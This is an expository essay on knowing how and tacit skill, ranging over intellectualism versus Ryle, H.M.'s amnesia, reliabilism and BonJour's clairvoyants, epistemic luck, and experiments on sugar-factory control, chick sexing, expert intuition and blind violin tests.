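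But ability alone isn't enough for knowing how either, as an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley shows. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but he hates the way she unconsciously taps her cigarette packet whenever she smokes. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries, yet it seems wrong to say she knows how to annoy him. The glassblower who taps her pipe may be in the same position. If the tap settles the glass but she thinks her breath does it, she settles the glass every day without knowing how to.

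An intellectualist can say that Susie lacks the knowledge that tapping is a way to annoy Joe, while an anti-intellectualist can say that she lacks the ability to annoy him intentionally. Philosophers on both sides mostly accept that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it, but they disagree about whether intentional action requires beliefs about what will work. Many theories of action imply that it does, because acting intentionally means having a plan. Kieran Setiya objects that someone recovering from paralysis might clench a fist intentionally without believing that it would work. Intellectualists answer that such a person may still be fairly confident, and that this could be enough.

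Susie's case is also a problem for Stalnaker's undemanding idea of belief. She is disposed to tap whenever she wants to annoy Joe, and tapping does annoy him, so she would seem to believe that it does. Intellectualists can avoid this result by counting only what people do intentionally. The founder draws the rod across the metal on purpose, but if she has never noticed that she is watching the skin, it's doubtful that she watches it on purpose. Intellectualists would then have to say either that she doesn't know how to judge a melt, which is implausible, or that she knows something vaguer, such as that she can tell when the metal is ready by looking at it in this way.

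### What H.M. learned and what he forgot

Both sides have cited an amnesic patient known as H.M. as evidence. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed parts of both his medial temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold new information for only a short time. His intelligence was unharmed. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that his IQ was 104 shortly before the operation and 118 nine years later. But after six months in a job that included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames, he could not describe the work.

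Brenda Milner, the psychologist who first studied H.M., had him trace a star by drawing a line between its two outlines while he could see his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* explains that researchers usually measure how long a person takes and how often the line crosses a border. Over three days H.M. became faster and made fewer errors, yet Milner recalls in a conference abstract from AAAS (2013) that even on the last trial he was unaware of ever having done the task.

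Milner's original report gave no results from healthy people for comparison. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues provided them in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (1993). They found that amnesic patients, including H.M., learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people and could transfer the skill to a different pattern. According to Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, H.M. did seven trials on each of three successive days, with further sessions after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He still had the skill at the end.

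H.M. showed one kind of learning without the other in a maze he explored by touch. Over 80 trials he got through it faster and faster, but he never learned the correct sequence of turns at its ten choice points.

In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak (2008) argues that H.M. is a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson. One task H.M. improved at, Rotary Pursuit, was keeping a stylus on a moving target. Bzdak says that H.M. knew how to do this task but did not know that such-and-such was a way for him to do it. H.M. kept no memory of having done the task, and on a new day he would not have agreed that any particular method worked. His case therefore differs from that of an ordinary person who knows a method but is bad at describing it. Bzdak thinks it unlikely that H.M. had beliefs he could not bring to mind.

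The contrast is less sharp than Bzdak makes it. He counts the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, among the skills H.M. acquired, but in later tests H.M. could not learn it. H.M. also retained a few facts. Milner and colleagues report that he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved to after the operation, and that he knew President Kennedy had been assassinated. So we can't infer from his amnesia alone that he had no factual knowledge of a task. Still, it is hard to see what fact about mirror tracing he could have retained, since he did not even find the task familiar.

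Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, instead emphasise that H.M. needed someone to explain the task each time before he traced the star. They compare this with a study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could guess by looking. The patients got better at handling the tools from day to day, but only because someone told them every day what the tools were for and how to use them. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that skill combines knowledge of facts, such as what to do to start, with motor acuity, the increasing smoothness and precision of a movement. The patients kept losing the factual knowledge but retained their motor acuity, which in Stanley and Krakauer's view is not knowledge.

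The daily instructions show that H.M. needed some factual knowledge to do the task, but they can't explain why he did better on the third day than on the first, because he presumably heard much the same thing each time. Also, telling H.M. to trace the star is telling him what the task is, and a person can need to hear this without lacking know-how. A founder who forgets overnight which casting the customer ordered hasn't forgotten how to cast it. Roy and Park's patients are better evidence for Stanley and Krakauer, because they had forgotten how to use the tools and not just what someone wanted them to do.

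Acuity also may not cover everything that H.M. learned. People automatically correct hand movements that go astray, but in a mirror the usual correction goes the wrong way and can make the error worse. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* describes evidence that this automatic process still hinders people in mirror tasks after a few days of practice. In an experiment with longer training, the harmful correction weakened on average, though people differed considerably. H.M. may therefore have not only become steadier but also learned a new relation between what he saw and how to move, which an anti-intellectualist could reasonably call know-how.

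Intellectualists need not follow Stanley and Krakauer here. Pavese treats the brain's representations of movement as the kind of practical representation that know-how requires, even though they do not involve concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yuri Cath suggests that they might be a prerequisite for know-how rather than part of it. Stanley and Krakauer, Pavese, and Cath can all accept that H.M. improved and that he needed instructions, so his results do not settle which view is right. They differ over which part of his performance to call know-how.

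### What follows for process know-how

On the intellectualist view, the founder knows a truth about how she can judge a melt. That truth depends on her own eyes and arm as well as on how bronze behaves, which founders can't change by agreement. A founder with poor eyesight might need a different method. The know-how is therefore partly about the founder herself, but that doesn't make it a convention.

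On Ryle's view, her knowledge does not consist in believing a truth, though whether she succeeds still depends on the metal. Some philosophers go further and treat even knowledge of facts as a kind of ability; Czarnecki, in *Knowledge-How*, lists Stephen Hetherington among them. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, takes the middle position that know-how only sometimes consists in knowing propositions. This position fits a workshop well, where one person may have learned a furnace setting from a card and how to turn a pipe steadily from years of practice.

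Both sides agree that know-how is knowledge, though Stanley and Krakauer would exclude some of what a glassblower has learned to do by hand. Their agreement is not strong evidence against someone who doubts that skill is knowledge, because both sides start from the ordinary expression "knows how". We also say that ants know how to carry food back to the nest, but we may not mean that they have knowledge in the same sense as people.

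A better reason to distinguish the founder from an ant or a sieve comes from Aristotle, whom Stanley and Krakauer discuss. He held that people with a craft can make mistakes on purpose, and that medical science can produce disease as well as health. A founder who knows how to judge a melt can deliberately pour too early to show an apprentice what a bad casting looks like, whereas a sieve can't choose to sort gravel wrongly. This ability to use a method or withhold it shows that her success is more than a fixed response to the metal, though it doesn't settle whether she knows a proposition.

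## Knowing without being able to give reasons

If a customer asks the founder how she knows that the bronze is ready, she may have no better answer than that she can tell. A sceptic could accept that she has a valuable skill and still deny that she knows the bronze is ready, arguing as follows:

1. A person knows something only if they are justified in believing it.
2. A person is justified in believing something only if they can give reasons for it.
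3. The founder cannot give reasons for believing that the bronze is ready.
4. Therefore the founder does not know that the bronze is ready.

The argument is about a judgement, so people who agree with Ryle can reply that it doesn't affect know-how, because know-how does not consist in believing anything. Intellectualists can't give that reply, because they think the founder's know-how is itself knowledge of the fact that watching the skin is a way for her to judge a melt. She may have no reasons to offer for believing this either.

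### Reasons and reliability

Philosophers who accept the second premise, or something close to it, are internalists about justification. Laurence BonJour, whom Hauptli (2013) quotes in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, calls a theory internalist if it requires everything that justifies a belief to be accessible to the believer. Externalists allow some of what justifies a belief to be inaccessible to the believer. They can point out that a small child who sees a dog seems to know that a dog is there, although the child has never thought about whether eyesight is reliable.

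The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's original version, a true belief is knowledge when it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), part of the theory's appeal is that it explains knowledge in terms we can understand without relying on notions like justification. On this theory, whether the founder knows that a melt is ready depends on whether melts tend to be ready when she thinks they are.

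Philosophers often illustrate reliabilism with an imaginary chicken-sexer, who sorts chicks into males and females almost without error but has no idea how she does it. In some versions, she thinks she relies on sight but actually relies on smell. If reliabilism is true, she knows that the chick in her hand is male, and the second premise is false.

BonJour tried to show that reliability is not enough for knowledge. His first examples were clairvoyants who had evidence against their beliefs or their powers. One of them, Casper, had often tried to confirm his power and failed, although it was working perfectly this time. Externalists could deal with these cases by adding that a person must not have good reasons for doubt. BonJour therefore imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his power, who comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in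 New York.

BonJour thinks Norman is irresponsible to believe that the President is in New York, because people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs. Someone who knew about Norman's clairvoyance could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer, but Norman doesn't know about it. Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour holds that it would be more rational for Norman to bet on that than on the President being in New York, even though his clairvoyance never fails.

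The appeal to duty is the weaker part of this argument. Zalabardo objects in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that it relies on a highly questionable idea of responsibility, and an example from Robert Fogelin supports the objection. We can usually tell without looking that our legs are slightly apart. Most people have never heard of the sense involved, which depends on receptors in the muscles and joints, let alone considered whether to trust it. Yet they aren't irresponsible to believe that their legs are apart. A glassblower relies on the same sense to know the position of her wrists.

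Still, people have checked their sense of their own limbs thousands of times without meaning to, whereas Norman has never checked his clairvoyance. Whenever people look down, their legs are where they felt them to be.

### What a record of success adds

Most people would imagine that the chicken-sexer has had her judgements checked. Someone corrected her while she was learning, and the chicks grew up to be hens or cocks, which showed whether she was right. When BonJour later rewrote his example with a clairvoyant called Amanda, he specified that she had never checked any of her beliefs and that nobody had given her evidence about them. Keith Lehrer's similar character, Mr Truetemp, has a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, but he doesn't know about the device and never looks at a thermometer.

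In *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012), Jennifer Nagel argues that Amanda and Truetemp are less reliable than they seem. People normally stop to consider whether to accept a strange thought, and this conscious evaluation is reliable only if they have something to base it on. Amanda and Truetemp have nothing to base it on but accept their thoughts anyway. Their beliefs therefore come from an accurate first stage followed by a careless second one, and a reliabilist can agree that they don't know. This plausibly explains why the examples seem so odd, although BonJour could insist that Amanda's acceptance is just another part of a process that never goes wrong. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several earlier reliabilist replies and appeals instead to higher-order defeat, in which a doubt about how a belief arose undermines its justification.

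A record of success also gives the chicken-sexer a reason she can state. Her chance of sorting 20 chicks correctly by guessing would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After passing such a test, she can argue that this chick is probably male because it strikes her as male, and chicks that strike her as male nearly always are. She still can't explain how she tells, but the third premise of the sceptic's argument is false in her case. She can now treat her own impressions as the readings of a reliable instrument, whereas only an outside observer could treat Norman's beliefs that way.

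The chicken-sexer has the same sort of reason to trust her judgment as a furnace operator has to trust a gauge, often with no idea how it works. If that reason is enough for the operator to know the temperature, it should be enough for her to know the sex of the chick, even if one objects that her reason is about her and not about the chick.

Internalists and reliabilists still disagree about the period before she learns her score. An internalist would say that she begins to know on the day she hears it, while a reliabilist would say that she already knew and has now found that out. The internalist's answer is a little strange because the score does not improve her sorting, though it does change how confident she should be in it. The two theories will usually agree about experienced workers who have seen their own results.

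A good record is not always evidence of skill, however. Suppose the founder judges 100 melts, pours the 70 she thinks are ready, and gets 68 sound castings, a success rate of 97%. If 97% of all the melts would have given sound castings regardless of when she poured them, she would have done as well by choosing at random. The record doesn't show how the other 30 melts would have turned out, because she reheated them or threw them away. To test her judgement, someone has to pour some metal that she considers unready, as she does when she shows an apprentice what a bad casting looks like.

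A bad record can also be misleading. If a careless moulder keeps spoiling the founder's castings, the founder may reasonably begin to doubt her eye even though it is reliable. She would then be in Casper's position, with a reliable skill and good reason not to trust it.

### Nagel's complaint about grammar

Even a fair record shows only how well a skill works, not whether the person knows the rules that describe it. Thomas Nagel, criticising Chomsky, denied that a child knows the universal principles of grammar, because the child could not recognise them or assess whether they are correct. According to the New York Review of Books, Chomsky was irritated by complaints of this kind and told philosophers to say that children "cognize" grammar if they disliked the word "know". He cared more about what the research would find than about the choice of word.

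Nagel accepted that people can know things unconsciously. In *Linguistics and Epistemology* (1969), he used an example from psychoanalysis to explain how the concept of knowledge could enter into Chomsky's hypotheses, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*. A patient may deny having a certain feeling and later recognise it when an analyst describes it. For this to count as unconscious knowledge, Nagel thought, the patient must recognise the feeling "from the inside", not just infer it from their own behaviour. He believed that speakers often recognise accurate statements of grammatical rules in this way. Stephen Stich replied that most of the rules linguists propose are too abstract and technical for speakers to recognise like this.

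This condition is stricter than it may seem. An operator who watches a film of herself easing off the pressure, and agrees that this is what she does, may only be inferring it from the film. She would have to recognise it from a description alone. But this recognition can be wrong. If a founder judges melts by the skin but believes that she goes by colour, a description of the right colour may give her a strong feeling that she has used it all along. A better test would be to hide the skin from her and see whether her judgement gets worse.

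Nagel's other condition is that the knower must be able to assess what she knows. A founder can meet this condition more easily than a speaker can, because a speaker can check a sentence only against what other speakers say, while a founder can saw a casting in half and look for holes. If her castings are sound, she has a justification for her method that does not depend on what other founders do.

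The glassblower may not be able to assess each part of her method separately, though. She has never tried leaving out the tapping of the pipe, so the quality of her bulbs doesn't show that tapping helps. The timing of her wrist muscles is even harder to assess, since she can't vary it at will. Nagel's complaint therefore has some force against saying that she knows the rules governing her muscles, but very little against saying that she knows how to blow a bulb.

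It also matters who sees the results. If a separate department tests every bulb and never tells the glassblower what it finds, the managers have good reason to rely on her, but she has been given none. In that respect she is like Norman, though she could easily change this by asking to see the figures.

### Success by luck

A person can have a long record of success and still be wrong about what produces it. In Hawley's example, Susie smokes to annoy Joe and succeeds every time, but only because she taps her cigarette packet without noticing. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, suggest that Susie does not annoy Joe intentionally because she doesn't know that tapping is the means. Her success is reliable, but it is lucky that she always taps the packet when she smokes.

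Not every mistake about causes has this effect. A smith might recite a rhyme while he heats a blade, believing that the words harden it, when only the time the rhyme takes matters. He recites the rhyme on purpose, and heating a blade for that long does harden it. It seems fair to say that he knows how to harden a blade but not why his method works, as was true of the smiths who forged Damascus steel.

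Luck can also affect how someone learns a method. In an example from the philosopher Yuri Cath, Charlie looks up how to change a light bulb in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The book's disgruntled author filled it with false instructions, but a computer error at the printer's replaced the light bulb entry in Charlie's copy alone with random text that happened to be correct. Cath thinks that Charlie now knows how to change a bulb but does not know that the method he read is a way to do it, because his belief is true only by accident. If Cath is right, knowing how is not a kind of knowing that.

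Stanley and Williamson had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar story. In theirs, Bob learns to fly in a simulator from an impostor who means to give him bad advice but, through incompetence, gives him exactly the right advice. They deny that Bob knows how to fly. Ted Poston disagrees, because Bob would handle a real aeroplane as well as anyone who had taken a proper course.

Stanley also replies to Cath that people are just as willing to ascribe knowledge of facts in some lucky cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from John Hawthorne in which a teacher hands each child a note naming a city, and only one note says "Vienna". It seems natural to say that one of the children knows the capital of Austria, even though that child was merely lucky to get the right note. Our willingness to say that Charlie "knows how" may be equally loose.

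Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*, try to settle the matter by distinguishing two kinds of luck. Intervening luck comes between a person's competent effort and their success. For example, someone mistakes a big hairy dog for a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field, which is true only because a real sheep is hidden behind the dog. With environmental luck, the effort succeeds in the normal way but could easily have failed because of the surroundings. For example, someone sees a real sheep in a field full of convincing imitations, but could easily have looked at an imitation instead.

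A glassworks could provide examples of both intervening and environmental luck. Suppose that a certain glass needs annealing at 520 °C. In a case of intervening luck, a worker's instruction sheet says 480 because of a typing error, but the gauge on her kiln happens to read 40 degrees too low. She heats the kiln until the gauge shows 480, and the glass comes out sound because the errors cancel out. In a case of environmental luck, the gauge is accurate and the sheet correctly says 520, but she took the sheet from a drawer in which the other nine give wrong temperatures.

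Carter and Pritchard argue that intervening luck rules out both knowing how and knowing that, whereas environmental luck rules out only knowing that. On their view, the worker who took the right sheet from the drawer knows how to anneal the glass but does not know that 520 °C is the right temperature. They support this with the case of Charlie, who picks a guide to changing a bulb and later finds out that it was the only genuine one on a shelf of fakes. Surely he would not conclude that he hadn't known how to change a bulb. But they compare this mainly with knowing where to buy a bulb, and say only that his verdict there would be less clear. An intellectualist could ask whether Charlie would deny having known that a bulb goes in this way. If he wouldn't, environmental luck gives no reason to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

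Pavese and colleagues tested what people without philosophical training say about intervening luck. They gave 478 Americans short stories in which someone acts on a true belief, and in half of the stories the belief is true only by accident. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever has been promoted. He thinks that it was Ed and that a certain email address is Ed's, but Susan got the job and the address is hers. Participants rated three statements on a scale from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages over all the stories.

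| Statement | Ordinary belief | Lucky belief |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the fact is so | 33 | −14 |
| The person knows how to do it | 40 | 4 |
| The person did it intentionally | 43 | −10 |

Luck made people much less willing to ascribe know-how, which counts against Cath and Poston. But on average people were roughly neutral about whether the person had know-how, while they tended to deny that the person knew the fact. The stories are also a poor guide to skill, because knowing how to email someone is mostly a matter of knowing their address. Alvin would have needed no further practice once he had the address.

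In process work, luck of this kind tends not to last. After fifty good batches, the worker with the faulty gauge has excellent evidence that heating this kiln until the gauge shows 480 gives sound glass, so she knows this, however she first came to believe it. She is still wrong about the temperature and will find out when someone repairs the gauge or she moves to another kiln, whereas the worker who took the right sheet from the drawer has no such error to discover.

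### Why being told may not be enough

Charlie learned his method from a book, and people often learn facts by being told. Poston argues that know-how is different, using two examples that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents together. If Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, who believes him, then John knows it too. If Mark knows how John could swim and tells him, John may still be unable to swim. If knowing how were a kind of knowing that, it seems John should have been able to learn how to swim by being told.

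A worker who already knows how to run a kiln can sometimes learn to anneal a new kind of glass from one sentence giving the temperature and time. A beginner who hears the same sentence can't, because he doesn't yet know how to carry out some of the steps. So the line between knowing facts and knowing how isn't sharp, and it depends partly on what the listener can already do.

Intellectualists can also reply that people cannot pass on some knowledge of facts just by telling others. A witness to a murder knows what happened in a way that a jury doesn't, even if the jury believes all the testimony. For example, the witness may be able to recognize the murderer's walk. What the witness knows is still a fact about the murder. Similarly, the founder may know a fact about the skin on the bronze in a way that she could not pass on to an apprentice by describing it.

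This reply shows that Poston's argument is not conclusive, but intellectualists still have to explain the role of practice. The jury lacks an experience. An apprentice could stand beside the founder for a week, see everything she sees, and still misjudge the melt, because he also needs practice. Intellectualists can appeal to practical modes of presentation, but critics already doubt that these are anything more than the ability itself.

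A person can still be told the reasons that the sceptic demanded. If the foundry's inspector tells the apprentice that his last hundred judgements were right, including those about metal he wanted to reheat, the apprentice gains a reason to trust his eye. The inspector can give him this reason without being able to judge a melt, but could not have given him the ability to judge one.

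## Tests of skill that experts cannot explain

A foundry inspector can score an apprentice's judgements without knowing how the apprentice makes them. Psychologists have scored several hard-to-explain skills in the same way and tested how much practitioners could say about their methods.

### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simple systems on a computer. The best known is a sugar factory. In each round the learner chooses a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, and the computer shows how much sugar the factory produced, between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. The aim is to keep output at 9,000 tons. Nobody tells the learner the rule:

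*P*(now) = 2 × *W* − *P*(before) + *e*

*P* is the output in thousands of tons, *W* is the workforce in hundreds, and *e* is a random step of −1, 0 or 1. The table follows an imaginary learner who starts with an output of 6.

| Round | Output before | Workforce | Calculation | Output now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 − 6 + 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 14 − 12 + 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 − 3 − 1 | 8 |
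| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 − 8 + 1 | 9 |

She begins by hiring 9 workers because the target is 9, and output overshoots. She then lays off workers, which seems sensible, but output collapses. The best workforce is always halfway between the target and the last output, so after an output of 12 she should have employed 10 or 11 workers. In round 3, she should lay off one more worker even though output is far too low.

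The random step prevents anyone from hitting 9 every time, so the experimenters also counted 8 and 10 as hits. A learner who knew the rule would hit the target in about 25 of 30 rounds, compared with about four for someone choosing at random.

Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but did not by itself improve their control. The people who controlled the systems best were significantly worse at answering the questions. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think that people have two ways of learning. They can learn through selective effort and report what they learned, or they can passively pick up which things go together without being able to report it. If so, a plant operator could get steadily better at her job without learning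 anything she could add to the manual.

### Whether the questions asked for the right knowledge

In 1989 the psychologist William Stanley and his colleagues gave learners a more natural way to say what they knew, by having them stop at intervals to record advice for an unseen partner on how to control the system. Newcomers who received this advice did better than newcomers without it, so the learners could say something useful. But the learners' own control improved well before their advice became much help, which suggests that their skill developed faster than their ability to explain it.

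David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that many experiments of this kind used the wrong questions. To show that people have knowledge they can't report, an experimenter has to ask for the information they are using, with a test sensitive enough to detect it. One question about the sugar factory gave a workforce of 600 and an output of 6,000 tons, and asked what the output would be if the next workforce were 900. The answer is 12,000 tons. A learner who relies on the rule "when output is 8,000 tons, hire 800 workers" has no reason to know that answer, but she could easily state her rule.

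Researchers have used better questions to find reportable knowledge in another task that people supposedly learn without awareness. In this task, people respond as quickly as they can to signals that follow a hidden repeating sequence. Perruchet and Amorim (1992), in *Conscious knowledge and changes in performance in sequence learning*, asked people to recall the sequence or recognise parts of it, and found reliable explicit knowledge.

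*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a simple explanation for why good controllers answered worse than bad ones. The factory has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, so there are 144 combinations. A good controller keeps returning to the few combinations near the target, while a bad one may see what happens in many more. The questions were drawn from all 144, so they favoured people who had kept losing control. In the same way, an operator who never lets her furnace overheat may know less about an overheated furnace than a less skilled colleague does.

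Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 people at the University of Bonn, who each played two blocks of 30 rounds. As predicted, people who hit the target more often saw fewer different combinations, and people who saw more combinations answered more questions correctly. The effect depends on how much people have learned, because someone who learns nothing will do badly at both hitting the target and answering questions, while someone who works out the rule will do well at both.

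The scores from Bonn also make the original contrast between skill and the ability to explain it look less dramatic. People hit the target in an average of 7.6 rounds in the first block and about 9 in the second, an improvement too small to be statistically significant. They answered about 5 of the 12 questions correctly, when guessing would have given them 3 at most. Although Berry and Broadbent's learners controlled the factory somewhat better, the Bonn participants were only modestly good at both controlling the system and describing it.

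Learners may be relying on memories of particular rounds instead of a rule. A complete guide to hitting the target would need only 12 entries, one for each possible output, and a learner who remembered the few entries near 9 would do quite well. Buchner and colleagues doubt that this is all people learn, since learners may also use rules of thumb. Changing the target to 5 would be one way to find out, because the halfway rule would still work but most of the remembered cases would be useless.

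If learners do rely on cases, their know-how consists largely of small facts about the factory, roughly as an intellectualist would expect. Those facts would be about the world, or at least about the program, because the learners could not change what 800 workers produce by agreeing on a different figure.

### Sexing day-old chicks

People can learn something about the sugar factory within an hour, but learning to sex chicks professionally takes months or years. Hatcheries want to remove the males before paying to feed them, but features such as the rooster's comb don't appear until a month after hatching. The professional opens the chick's vent with her fingers and examines the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. She can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. She knows which sense she is using and where she is looking, unlike the chicken-sexer philosophers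 imagine. But Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that professionals often claim to have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers look for. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of pictures for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished the males. He and Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

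Thirty-six students and staff at two universities then judged the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. People at one university took about a minute to read a page of instructions explaining where the bead was and what shapes to look for, while those at the other got no instructions. Everyone then judged the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also judged them.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
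|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices without instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | — |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This matters more than the novices' higher score, because they could have improved by using a trick unrelated to what professionals do, but then they would have had little reason to get the same pictures wrong.

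The novices had not become better at the job than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types of chick. When scores are weighted by how common each type is, the professionals' expected score was 84% and the instructed novices' was 90%. Professionals do much better than that with live chicks, probably because they can squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. In one picture the angle made a female's hollow bead look round, and all five professionals got it wrong. The novices hadn't learned to hold a chick and open its vent without hurting it.

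The professionals said they had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and an average of 3.3 years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They had spent much of the extra time learning rare types. One sexer put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for every correct bird and charged 35 cents for every mistake, so on 1,000 birds a sexer with 99% accuracy would have earned $6.40, and one with 95% would have owed $8.

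So a page of instructions can convey the main rule, but not all of a professional's skill. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types would help with much of the rest. None of the professionals they interviewed remembered seeing even a simple diagram during training. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but nobody had turned those words into a lesson. In Collins's terms, much of what seemed impossible to put into words was relational tacit knowledge, which people could tell one another but don't.

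### When intuition deserves trust

Chick sexers learn under unusually good conditions. Experts check a trainee's birds, and when professionals can't agree about a chick they cut it open and look. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain why this matters. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about intuition and found that they mostly didn't. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a kind of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something stored in memory. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

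- The environment is regular enough. There are stable relationships between cues that someone could identify and what happens next.
- The person has had a chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Kahneman and Klein compare these conditions with James Shanteau's 1992 review of expert performance. Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, soil judges, test pilots and chess masters. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because people can be skilled at one part of a job but not another. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

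Somebody must be able to identify the cues, but it need not be the expert. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. This is again the weak concept of tacit knowing, since the researchers, as observers, stated what the nurses could not.

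The first condition risks being circular. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer that such events are too complex to forecast. But if the experts' failure is our only evidence that the environment is irregular, then its irregularity can't explain why they failed. We need a separate measure of how predictable it is, such as how well a statistical formula does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65, and did worse in 8. The formulas were often wrong too, which supports the idea that the cues were weak.

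An experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests that inconsistency was also a problem. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's decisions. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were derived from. Each formula was based only on its clinician's decisions, and its advantage was that it treated similar cases the same way every time. The clinicians may have had a feel for patients that no formula could capture, but whatever the formulas left out was making the clinicians' judgements worse.

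Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease. When the patients fell ill, he had good reason to trust his hunches, because they appeared to be accurate.

People's confidence is a poor guide to their skill, even when they get accurate feedback. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

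### Old violins and new ones

Violinists practise for decades and have well-trained ears, but they rarely find out whether they can hear a violin's age. Most believe that the instruments of Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù", who worked in Italy about three centuries ago, sound better than other violins, particularly new ones. One acoustician wrote that any musician could immediately tell whether he was playing an old violin or a modern one.

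Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, in *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), tested these beliefs at a violin competition in Indianapolis. They borrowed two violins by Stradivari and one by Guarneri, worth about $10 million in all, and chose three new ones worth about a hundredth as much. In a dim hotel room, 21 experienced violinists tried them while wearing welders' goggles. The researchers put a dab of scent under each chinrest to hide the smell of old wood and varnish. The researcher who handed over the violins didn't know which was which either.

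When they could choose one violin to take home, 13 of the 21 players chose a new one. The least popular instrument was a Stradivari from about 1700. Of the 17 players who answered a question about where their favourite came from, three correctly guessed whether it was old or new, seven guessed wrong, and seven had no idea.

Some musicians objected to the setting. One distinguished violinist, quoted in National Geographic, said, "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot." A musician on the Eastman School of Music's *About that Strad vs modern violin study thingy…* guaranteed completely different results in a concert hall. The team therefore ran a second test near Paris, partly in a 300-seat hall, with ten renowned soloists and twelve violins. *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014) reports that six of the ten chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour. According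 to The Strad's *blind tested soloists unable to tell stradivarius violins from modern instruments*, 31 guesses about the violins' ages were right, 33 were wrong and 5 were indeterminate.

The players might still have missed something, because violinists often say that an old Italian violin sounds quiet to the person playing it but carries to the back of the hall. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017) put soloists behind a screen and asked listeners to compare three Stradivari violins with three new ones. The 55 listeners near Paris and 82 in New York judged that the new violins carried better, and the New York listeners also preferred their sound. The Paris audience guessed the ages of seven violins and was right in 122 of 273 guesses (45%).

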